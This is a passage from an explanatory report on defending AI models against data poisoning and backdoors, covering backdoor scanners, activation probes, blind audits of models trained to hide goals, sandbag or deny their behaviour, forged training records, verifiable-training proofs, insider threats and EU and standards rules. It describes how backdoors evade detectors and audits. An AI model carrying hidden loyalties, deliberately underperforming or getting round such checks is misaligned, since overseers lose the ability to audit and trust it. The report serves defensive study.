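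The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 21% false alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time. On a website with thousands of models, even a 1% rate would probably produce more false alarms than real finds, because few of the models are likely to have backdoors. A suspected trigger is easy to check, though, since anyone with the model can type it in and see what happens.

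The tests also favoured memorisation. For the fixed sentence, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the model saw the trigger over a thousand times. The tests don't show whether a model would repeat 250 poisoned documents seen among hundreds of billions of pretraining tokens. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the method on their own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the training data, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

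The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted largely lacked the third sign, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

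The last step also requires some idea of what harm to test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A clean result therefore shows that none of the ten candidates caused either behavior, and a backdoor with a different effect would need its own test.

### Reading the activations

Detecting a backdoor as it activates can be easier than finding its trigger in advance. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations for each prompt and raises an alarm if the sum is above a threshold. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built such probes for sleeper-agent models, using pairs of contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99%, meaning a prompt about to cause bad behaviour scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99%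 of the time. It also cautions that the probes may not work on other model families, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

A probe needs access to the activations every time someone uses the model, so a customer who rents the model over the internet can't run one. Recognising a trigger also doesn't always help to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers cause a switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers could suppress the behaviour by removing other features further along the path from trigger to output.

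Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model copies only the normal behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. An auditor can then read the top-ranked prompts for hints about the trigger.

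Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top of the list scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The list helps only if the prompts include something close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately added a few such groups because they assumed any large collection would contain them. This assumption is reasonable for a backdoor triggered by talk of Harry Potter, but much less so for one triggered by a random string.

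### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and others try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model, didn't.

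In a similar game the same year, Taylor and colleagues trained models to deliberately underperform on tests of ability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors could not identify these models with query access alone.

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models to audit, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or made-up citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to disclose the behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

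With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another model to write many text openings, had the suspect model continue them without the usual chat format, and gave the results to the agent. Tools that read the model's internal activations did worse overall, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models falsely reported having faults.

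These results are compatible with those of the human teams. The human teams with more access also had the training data, and people may use internal evidence better than a small AI agent does. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had a useful clue but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An auditor who finds nothing in a model of unknown origin can't tell which of these rates applies. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

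Some audits may fail because the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a new detection method. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and far more often than an untrained model did. The check used Qwen3-14B as the untrained model, so its result may not apply to the success rates above, which come from versions based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

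Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned models. When they asked the models directly about their preferences, an AI judge found something wrong every time, but it also found something wrong with a clean model 30% of the time. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Attackers who know the detectors

Attackers can also run a published detector and change a backdoor until it passes. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models that stays dormant until the buyer adapts the model to a new task by prompt learning, a method that takes little compute. The trigger worked in 0.10% of cases before adaptation, the same as in a clean model, and in close to 99% afterwards.

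The researchers tried six published defences on the poisoned models, and most of the models passed as clean. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, cleared all six models they examined. A third, MNTD, flagged the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. One of the removal methods suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. The scanners tested the models in their dormant state, so their clean results didn't apply to the adapted models that buyers would use.

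Defenders can reply that an attacker who has to evade several detectors will end up with a less reliable or more noticeable backdoor. BadBone partly supports this argument. Its attacker has to guess how the buyer will use the model, and the attack works only if the buyer chooses prompt learning and follows the supplier's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. In one case where the attacker guessed badly, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its intended task, which the buyer would have noticed. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide a backdoor from their own detection method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

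Evading the search for partial triggers also makes a backdoor less reliable, because one that responds only to the exact trigger fails if a website reformats the text or a user makes a typing error. But Haselhorst and colleagues tested what an attacker loses by evading only one detector, and these losses don't necessarily add up when there are several. BadBone escaped several scanners with a single trick because they all tested the model in the same state. A supplier who can edit the weights may be able to use the signature backdoor, which evades every efficient black-box test and still works every time.

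The argument is stronger when attackers can only contribute data, because they can't adjust the finished model until it passes. A developer can make the attackers' task harder by combining methods that check for different things, such as a filter on the training data, a scan of the weights and a probe during use. The developer can also keep at least one of these methods secret so that attackers can't practise against it.

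## Proving which data and steps produced a model

Filters and scanners look for anomalies in the data or the model, so an attacker can evade them by leaving no anomalies. A verifier can instead check whether the declared data and training steps produce the model's weights. This test may catch a backdoor that nobody can detect in the finished model.

The proofs of undetectability show that a backdoored model looks like one of the many models that honest training could have produced. A complete training record narrows these down to one. Suppose Snoogle has to take the random numbers for its first layer from a public generator with an agreed seed. The bank can run the same generator, and if Snoogle substitutes its own numbers, they won't match, however random they look. If Snoogle trains honestly and then adds a signature check to the weights, the bank can rerun the last steps of training and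 get a model without the check.

### What goes into the record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a record that works as follows:

1. The trainer computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of every training example.
2. The trainer hashes the whole list, together with a number r of their choice, to get the random seed: s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r), where H is a public hash function. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.
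3. The trainer runs the training in that order and saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies, called checkpoints, divide the run into segments.
4. The checker receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the order. The checker then picks some segments, reruns each from its first checkpoint, and compares the result with the next one.

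Deriving the seed from the data also stops a trainer from designing or reordering examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. The trainer would need to know what the weights will be when training reaches each example, but changing any example reshuffles the entire order.

The number r lets a trainer repeat an experiment with different seeds, but it also gives a dishonest trainer about four billion seeds to choose from. That is far too few to produce the matrix backdoor by luck. But Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a trainer who picks the seed may be able to bias a model while following the training procedure correctly. For example, Snoogle could train twenty models with different seeds and deliver one that approves a friend's application. The bank can prevent this by supplying r itself, for instance from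 a public lottery draw, after Snoogle hands over the hashes of the data.

### Rerunning a sample

Rerunning everything costs as much as the original training, so most schemes rerun only a sample. If b of N segments are false and the checker reruns k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − b, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from N. With 1,000 segments and 50 reruns, the checker catches a single false segment 5% of the time, ten false segments 40% of the time, and 100 false segments more than 99% of the time. To catch a single one 95% of the time, the checker would have to rerun 950.

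A supplier may need to falsify only one segment of the training run. Snoogle could insert its signature component halfway through, since later training typically doesn't change it. Choi and colleagues assume that a trainer will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. A 5% risk of being caught might deter a company that could lose its licence, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

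### Forged histories

A rerun rarely matches the original exactly, even when the trainer is honest, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when it adds from left to right, and 1.01 when it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time, and the resulting differences carry over into every later step.

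Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed *Proof-of-Learning* so that owners of stolen models could prove they had done the training. A checker reruns parts of the training and accepts each result that falls within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. To save computation, it reruns only the largest weight updates in each pass through the data, because they expected forged records to contain unusually large jumps. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training, because running gradient descent backwards is at least as hard as running it forwards.

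*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods of forgery that take much less computation than running training backwards. In one, the forger picks 1,000 evenly spaced points on a straight line between the starting weights and the final ones, presents them as checkpoints, and declares a learning rate close to zero. Suppose the checker's tolerance is 0.8% of the distance between the starting and final weights. When the checker reruns a segment, the weights barely move, so they end up about 0.1% of that distance from the next checkpoint and pass. This works even if the checker reruns every segment, and it takes less computation per update than running the model once on a batch of data. Snoogle could use it to give a backdoored model a false history of training on clean data.

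The second method exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check. If the checker reruns the five largest updates in each pass, the forger computes five large, genuine updates and makes up the rest. Choosing segments at random prevents this, but the checker then has a 5% chance of catching a single false segment, as before.

Zhang and others had published a forgery, but Fang and colleagues found that it worked only if the forger could set the spacing of the checkpoints. They also found that they could stop all the attacks known at the time by having the checker shrink the tolerance in proportion to the size of the update, so that a tiny update has to match very closely. Nobody has proved that this is enough, and Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

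### Checking what the model learned from

Choi and colleagues consider a stronger forger, who is willing to spend any feasible amount of computation to hide what a model learned from. They add a cheap test that covers every segment and relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d).

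In GPT-2, with 124 million weights, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the training segment that contained d. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. Checkpoints faked by interpolating linearly between two sets of weights don't show this pattern, because they weren't trained on the declared data. If the checker tests 1% of the examples, these checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any reruns.

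The test also exposes a trainer who skipped some of the declared data, but not one who added undeclared data, because the checker doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% more data, all undeclared code, to one segment of a run on web text. The weights changed by a suspiciously large amount over that segment, and rerunning the segment confirmed the mismatch.

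But 5% is much more data than an attacker may need to plant a backdoor. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so the extra code came to roughly 25 million. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their experiments with 250 documents totaling 420,000 tokens, about one sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions of data or small edits to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training, so the trainer can't hash it in advance.

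### Removing the noise

An adversary can hide small additions within the tolerance for rounding differences, so some researchers try to eliminate the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes that the trainer record which way certain intermediate results were rounded. An auditor with different hardware then rounds the same way and should get exactly the same weights.

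The auditor repeats the whole training run and compares hashes of the checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, the auditor and the trainer use binary search to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. They compare the middle checkpoint, move to the earlier half if it differs or the later half if it matches, and repeat. With 1,000 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough. A judge then has to rerun only the disputed step, which would also expose a false accusation by the auditor.

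Having an auditor repeat the training would catch a single undeclared document, but it requires a second full run and permission for the auditor to see everything. The method has worked for training an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

### Proving every step in secret

Many developers won't show outsiders their data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that they calculated every training update correctly from the data and starting weights they had committed to, without revealing anything else.

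*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that most such systems for large models use a technique called sumcheck, because training consists largely of long sums. Sumcheck saves the checker work, as a small example shows. Let f(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy, and suppose the trainer claims that the four values of f with x and y each set to 0 or 1 add up to 12.

1. The trainer adds up f over both values of y and sends the result, 2 + 8x. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12.
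2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 42. The trainer sends f(5, y) = 16 + 10y, and the checker confirms that 16 + 26 = 42.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 7, where the new formula gives 86, and calculates f(5, 7) directly. It is also 86, so the checker accepts.

A trainer who claimed 13 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. The trainer then has to keep lying until the direct calculation in step 3 exposes the error. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In practice, the values come from an enormous set, and cryptographic commitments let the checker confirm the last value without seeing the data.

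Such a proof takes much longer to produce than to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs of complete training steps for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each step, on a batch of 16 images, took 15 minutes to prove, so a single pass through 50,000 images would take more than a month to prove. Checking the proof takes 130 milliseconds, however long the training run.

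*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs of every update for models with up to 13 billion weights, the largest models with such proofs. The proofs cover only the fine-tuning of a LoRA adapter, not the original model, which may already contain a supplier's backdoor. Xia and colleagues report that for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore take up to three days to prove. If the same ratio held for pretraining, a one-month run would take 83 years to prove on the same hardware.

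Some faster systems prove less. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a proving time of 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights. They call their system a proof of training, but it proves only that the finished model gets a certain score on text chosen by the auditor. The auditor chooses the text after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test, but a backdoored model will still pass unless the text happens to include the trigger. Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to the best one for its data, which makes the choice of random seed almost irrelevant. Their method works for convex problems, whose loss has a single valley, but deep networks don't have that property.

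Xia and colleagues also list VeriDP, a system that proves a trainer added the declared noise for differential privacy. Such a proof would help with the privacy-based bounds on poisoning, which fail if the attacker controls the noise. VeriDP has handled models with up to 11.2 million weights. Training inside secure hardware is much faster than any of these proofs, but the checker then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

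### Checking the result with little data

A checker can also ignore the training run and test whether the result is nearly as good as possible. As *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised this idea in 2021 as PAC verification. A checker with few labelled examples exchanges messages with a powerful trainer whom they don't trust, and then either rejects or accepts a model h. Whatever the trainer does, with probability at least 1 − δ the checker either rejects or ends up with a model for which

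error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in the class) + ε.

An honest trainer must also be able to get a good model accepted, so the checker can't simply reject everything.

Measuring the error of h takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however complicated the class is. Ruling out a much better rule is harder, but the trainer can help. Suppose the bank wants the best rule of the form "approve everyone with a credit score of at least t". Snoogle proposes t = 500 and says it errs on 10% of applicants. To prove that no other threshold does better, Snoogle points to two groups, each making up 10% of applicants: people with scores from 500 to 550 who repaid their loans, and people with scores from 600 to 650 who defaulted. Any threshold up to 600 approves the whole second group, and any higher one rejects the whole first group. Every threshold therefore errs on at least 10% of applicants, and the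 bank only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

With one threshold, the bank could easily have learned the rule itself. Checking can take far fewer examples than learning when the rule is more complicated, and the trainer describes many groups while the checker tests whether the real data match the description. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification and this kind of matching test are closely related problems. Testing a description of d groups takes on the order of √d examples, while learning the groups' sizes takes on the order of d. If d is 10,000, that is roughly a hundredfold difference. However, the 2021 work also identifies a class of rules for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning.

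The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was produced, so it holds even if the trainer poisoned the data, chose the random numbers or edited the weights. Like an ordinary PAC guarantee, though, it limits only the average error and assumes clean examples, so the bank would still accept a model with Snoogle's rare trigger.

### Poison in the declared data

Suppose a developer trains on a web crawl that contains 250 poisoned documents, and they give the model a backdoor. The model still passes every check on its training record, because the hashes match and the seed and every update are correct. The developer may be honest and unaware of the backdoor.

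Digital signatures can extend the record back to the source. A publisher signs the hash of a data set or model, and anyone who downloads the file can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If users check the signature, an attacker can't edit a popular open model and pass it off as the original. A signature doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or unknowingly signs poisoned data.

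A good record also strengthens other defences. A company that gives each contractor's examples a separate vote has to know who wrote each example, and signed submissions would show this. If a user reports a bad output, the developer can search exactly the files that went into the model. The record also lets a developer estimate how many examples an outsider could have written, which is the number a poisoning certificate has to cover.

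The customer also needs to know that the recorded model is the one in use. Someone who downloads the weights can check this by comparing hashes, but someone who rents the model over the internet has no weights to hash. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which model is in use, but Xia and colleagues cite about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens.

### Three levels of company security

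Attackers may also work inside the company or break into its systems. Forethought distinguishes three levels of security, Plans A, B and C, in its January 2026 note on catastrophic poisoning.

| Plan | What the company does | What an attacker can still do | What might stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model, and audits the model | Get poison into the recorded data | Data filters and audits |
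| B | Prevents swapping and audits the model | Also add data that nobody recorded | Mainly audits |
| C | Audits the model | Also replace the audited model with another | Better security |

Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies are at Plan C. Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need to poison any data, because they can replace the model that passed the audit with one they have fine-tuned to serve them.

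Under Plan B, a data filter has limited use because the attacker can add data that bypasses it. Forethought thinks a hidden loyalty could plausibly get past the audits at this level, with or without a password to activate it. Forethought also expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end.

Plan A leaves the attacker with far fewer options. Forethought would start by testing the plan against a password that switches off a model's safeguards, which it considers the easiest of these attacks. It also describes a harder case, in which someone with access to a half-trained model uses it to design innocent-looking data that will push the weights towards a hidden loyalty. A company could respond by accepting data created during training only if its origin has been vetted.

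These rankings are one researcher's judgement and don't come from experiments. But the methods in this section suggest that Plan A is more practical than it may sound. A company that checks its own training already has the data, the weights and the right hardware, so it can use hashes and reruns and doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. It must start the record before training begins and keep it out of reach of the employees it is meant to guard against. Forethought notes that companies may need to build the necessary systems well before the danger arises.

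## What laws, standards and developers accept as assurance

A company with a complete training record still has to convince customers and regulators that its model is safe to use. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power do this with an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence, and the assumptions the argument depends on. Laws and standards on AI rarely require anything this explicit about data poisoning. They mostly require tests, documents and procedures, without limiting what an adversary could still do.

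### An assurance case for one tool call

Suppose a company fine-tunes an agent on examples from outside contractors and claims that an outsider who changes up to 17 fine-tuning examples cannot alter the payment call the agent makes in response to one specific request.

The argument is the vote certificate described earlier, with the examples split among 100 copies of the model. The evidence is that the winning prediction leads by 35 votes, enough to withstand 17 changes. The argument and evidence are short and easy to check, but they depend on several assumptions.

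| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders changed at most 17 examples | Signed submissions and a limit per contractor | One person signs up under several names |
| The pretrained model has no backdoor | The supplier's statement and a scan | A backdoor that all 100 copies inherit |
| Each copy learned only from its own examples | A training record and some reruns | An employee adds unrecorded data |
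| The agent receives exactly this request | Controls on the outside text it reads | An email with a false account number |
| The company deploys the system it certified | Hashes of the 100 copies | Engineers switch to one compressed copy |

The last assumption can fail without anyone meaning harm, because developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can design a language model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after compression. Tests of the original model therefore don't cover the compressed one.

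The company can estimate its overall confidence by adding up the chances that each of these assumptions fails. Suppose it puts them at 5%, 3%, 1%, 2% and 1% (invented numbers). The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 12%, even if the failures are related, so the company can be at least 88% confident in its claim. But such percentages are mostly judgements, since nobody knows what share of pretrained models contain backdoors.

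### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mentions poisoning by name. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

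- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a poisoning budget that a system must withstand, and it doesn't require a proof. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy, but a backdoor normally leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. The compliance guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns these duties into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and recorded its robustness tests. A provider could pass both checks with a model that has a backdoor with a rare trigger.

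Credit assessment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 would apply to the bank's loan model. An applicant who uses Snoogle's trigger is arguably an unauthorised third party, but the main duty to make the model resilient falls on Snoogle, as its provider. The Act also lets providers of credit models assess their own compliance, so the bank would be relying on an assessment by Snoogle, which planted the backdoor.

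These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Those standards could define what counts as an "appropriate" measure against poisoning.

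Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and hope their analysis will help the people writing the standards. They note that unexpected changes in a model's output can have adversarial or natural causes. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. The standards will also need separate tests for each, because a model that classifies blurred photographs correctly may still be fooled by a sticker planted by an attacker.

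Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't mention poisoned training data. A company with well-protected computers could still train on a poisoned web page, because the attacker doesn't have to break in. Whether Article 55 requires measures against such pages depends on whether the company counts poisoning among its systemic risks.

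### What the voluntary guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible" because many tasks have no learning algorithm with a security proof. They note that filters work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. They also cite a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features without some assumption about the attack. For example, if every photograph with a certain logo has the same label, the pattern may be real or an attacker may have planted it.

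Vassilev and colleagues find the results on certified training encouraging but say that applying it to very large models remains a challenge. Meanwhile, they suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage the model can do. In one place they overstate how hard detection is, describing Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors as undetectable in the information-theoretic sense, meaning even with unlimited computing power. The 2022 proofs rule out detection only by efficient tests.

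In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The announcement, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages organisations to review the guidance but doesn't oblige them to follow it. The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures, and a signed, append-only log of data changes. They also want buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data or model is free from known compromised data. This certification is a supplier's statement, not a mathematical proof, so an honest supplier could sign it without knowing that the training data contained 250 poisoned documents.

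For web crawls, the agencies suggest trusting information only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This may work for a caption that should match an image, but most documents contain something that appears nowhere else. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now. They call filtering training data for large models "a best-effort endeavor" and say developers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. They recommend formal verification only "when appropriate and possible".

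Two of the agencies' suggestions offer little protection against backdoors. One is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changed as the amount of clean data grew. The other is to watch for abrupt changes in performance, which the agencies consider more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones. But the performance of a model with a backdoor may not change at all until someone uses the trigger.

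ETSI, a European standards organisation, went into more detail in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides its provisions into requirements and recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, and WiredGov reports that Britain plans to align its own code of practice with it. A company that wants to follow the standard must, among other things:

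- analyse the threats to its systems and manage the risks (the standard only recommends that this analysis cover data poisoning)
- document where its public training data came from, how it obtained the data and how the model uses it
- publish hashes of any model components it releases
- test the system's security before release
- repeat evaluations on any released model it plans to use

The documentation requirement is based on the premise that developers will probably discover poison only after training, "if at all". ETSI recommends recording at least the address of each web page and the time of download. These records don't prevent poisoning, but if someone later reports that a site was serving poisoned pages on a certain day, the developer can check whether it downloaded any of them.

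Under the standard, a developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the company operating the system, which must tell users. This is close to disclosing the assumptions in an assurance case, but it applies only to threats the developer has identified. The standard also requires developers to ensure their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but the provision doesn't specify which attacks or how often the defence may fail. The standard recommends using independent security testers but doesn't require it.

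| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate measures and declared accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law, applying since August 2025 | Documented tests, and processes for risk and security |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Nothing specific, since it describes attacks and defences |
| NSA and CISA guidance | Voluntary | Processes, suppliers' statements and, ideally, test results |
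| ETSI standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Processes, documents and security tests |

None of the five requires a proof that a given amount of poison can't change a model's behaviour.

### What developers report

Developers' measurements are most useful for injected input. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra estimate how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Those figures could serve as evidence in an assurance case about attacks similar to those tested. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such evaluations describe a model at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve.

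The injection tests don't measure whether anyone poisoned the training data. Microsoft's tests of its backdoor scanner are more direct evidence on that question, but a company that ran the scanner and found nothing couldn't conclude that its model is clean.

Vassilev and colleagues observed in 2025 that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources. Without those details, a customer can't estimate how many documents an outside attacker could have planted, and so can't tell how large a poisoning budget a certificate would need to cover.

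A claim that a model has no hidden loyalty is harder to support. The developer would have to show that its record includes all the training data, that the deployed model came from that data, and that its audits would catch any loyalty the data could have produced. Hashes and reruns can provide good evidence for the first two, but the published evidence for the third, such as the results from AuditBench, is much weaker.

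A developer could test its own audits by planting a loyalty in some copies of a model without telling the auditors which copies. The system card could then report how many of the loyalties the auditors found and how often they wrongly flagged an unaltered copy. These results would be less informative about real attacks if the attackers used different methods from the team that planted the loyalties.

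### Quantified guarantees or layers of control

Some researchers want developers to prove quantified guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that a developer define a safety property mathematically, model the environment in which the AI system acts, and have a verifier prove that the system satisfies the property in that model. Supporters argue that testing can't establish how bad the worst case is, and that an adversary will look for whatever the tests missed. A quantified limit would also give regulators something to enforce, such as a certificate against 100 poisoned examples, whereas companies can disagree indefinitely about whether a filter is "appropriate".

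Others reply that present systems don't allow such proofs, so companies should combine careful processes with several layers of tests and controls. Vassilev and colleagues accept that most defences lack provable guarantees but still see value in adversarial testing before deployment. Such testing can close off many routes of attack and make an attack too difficult or not worth the effort. A company that waited for a proof would also have no protection in the meantime.

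Part of this disagreement is about cost. Avionics and cryptography have long used formal verification, but Vassilev and colleagues note that its high cost has mostly confined it to applications where regulations require it. Supporters of guarantees can therefore argue that AI developers lack proofs partly because nobody demands them. Regulation could lead to more funding for better tools, but it couldn't remove the mathematical obstacles. For example, the voting method needs at least 501 separately trained models to provide a certificate against 250 poisoned documents.

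How much layered defences help depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a data filter, a model scan and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that language models used as detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. An attacker who can practise on all three layers will also look for attacks that every layer misses, so a company needs to test the layers together before multiplying their miss rates.

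Regulators can require different standards of evidence for different systems. The AI Act's high-risk list includes uses, such as credit assessment, for which a small model may be enough. A loan model with a few dozen clearly defined inputs may be small enough for a verifier to prove that the last digits of the requested amount can't change the decision. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model that reads an applicant's emails. If the committee bases its standards on what is practical for language models, banks won't have to provide proofs about loan models even where existing tools can produce them.
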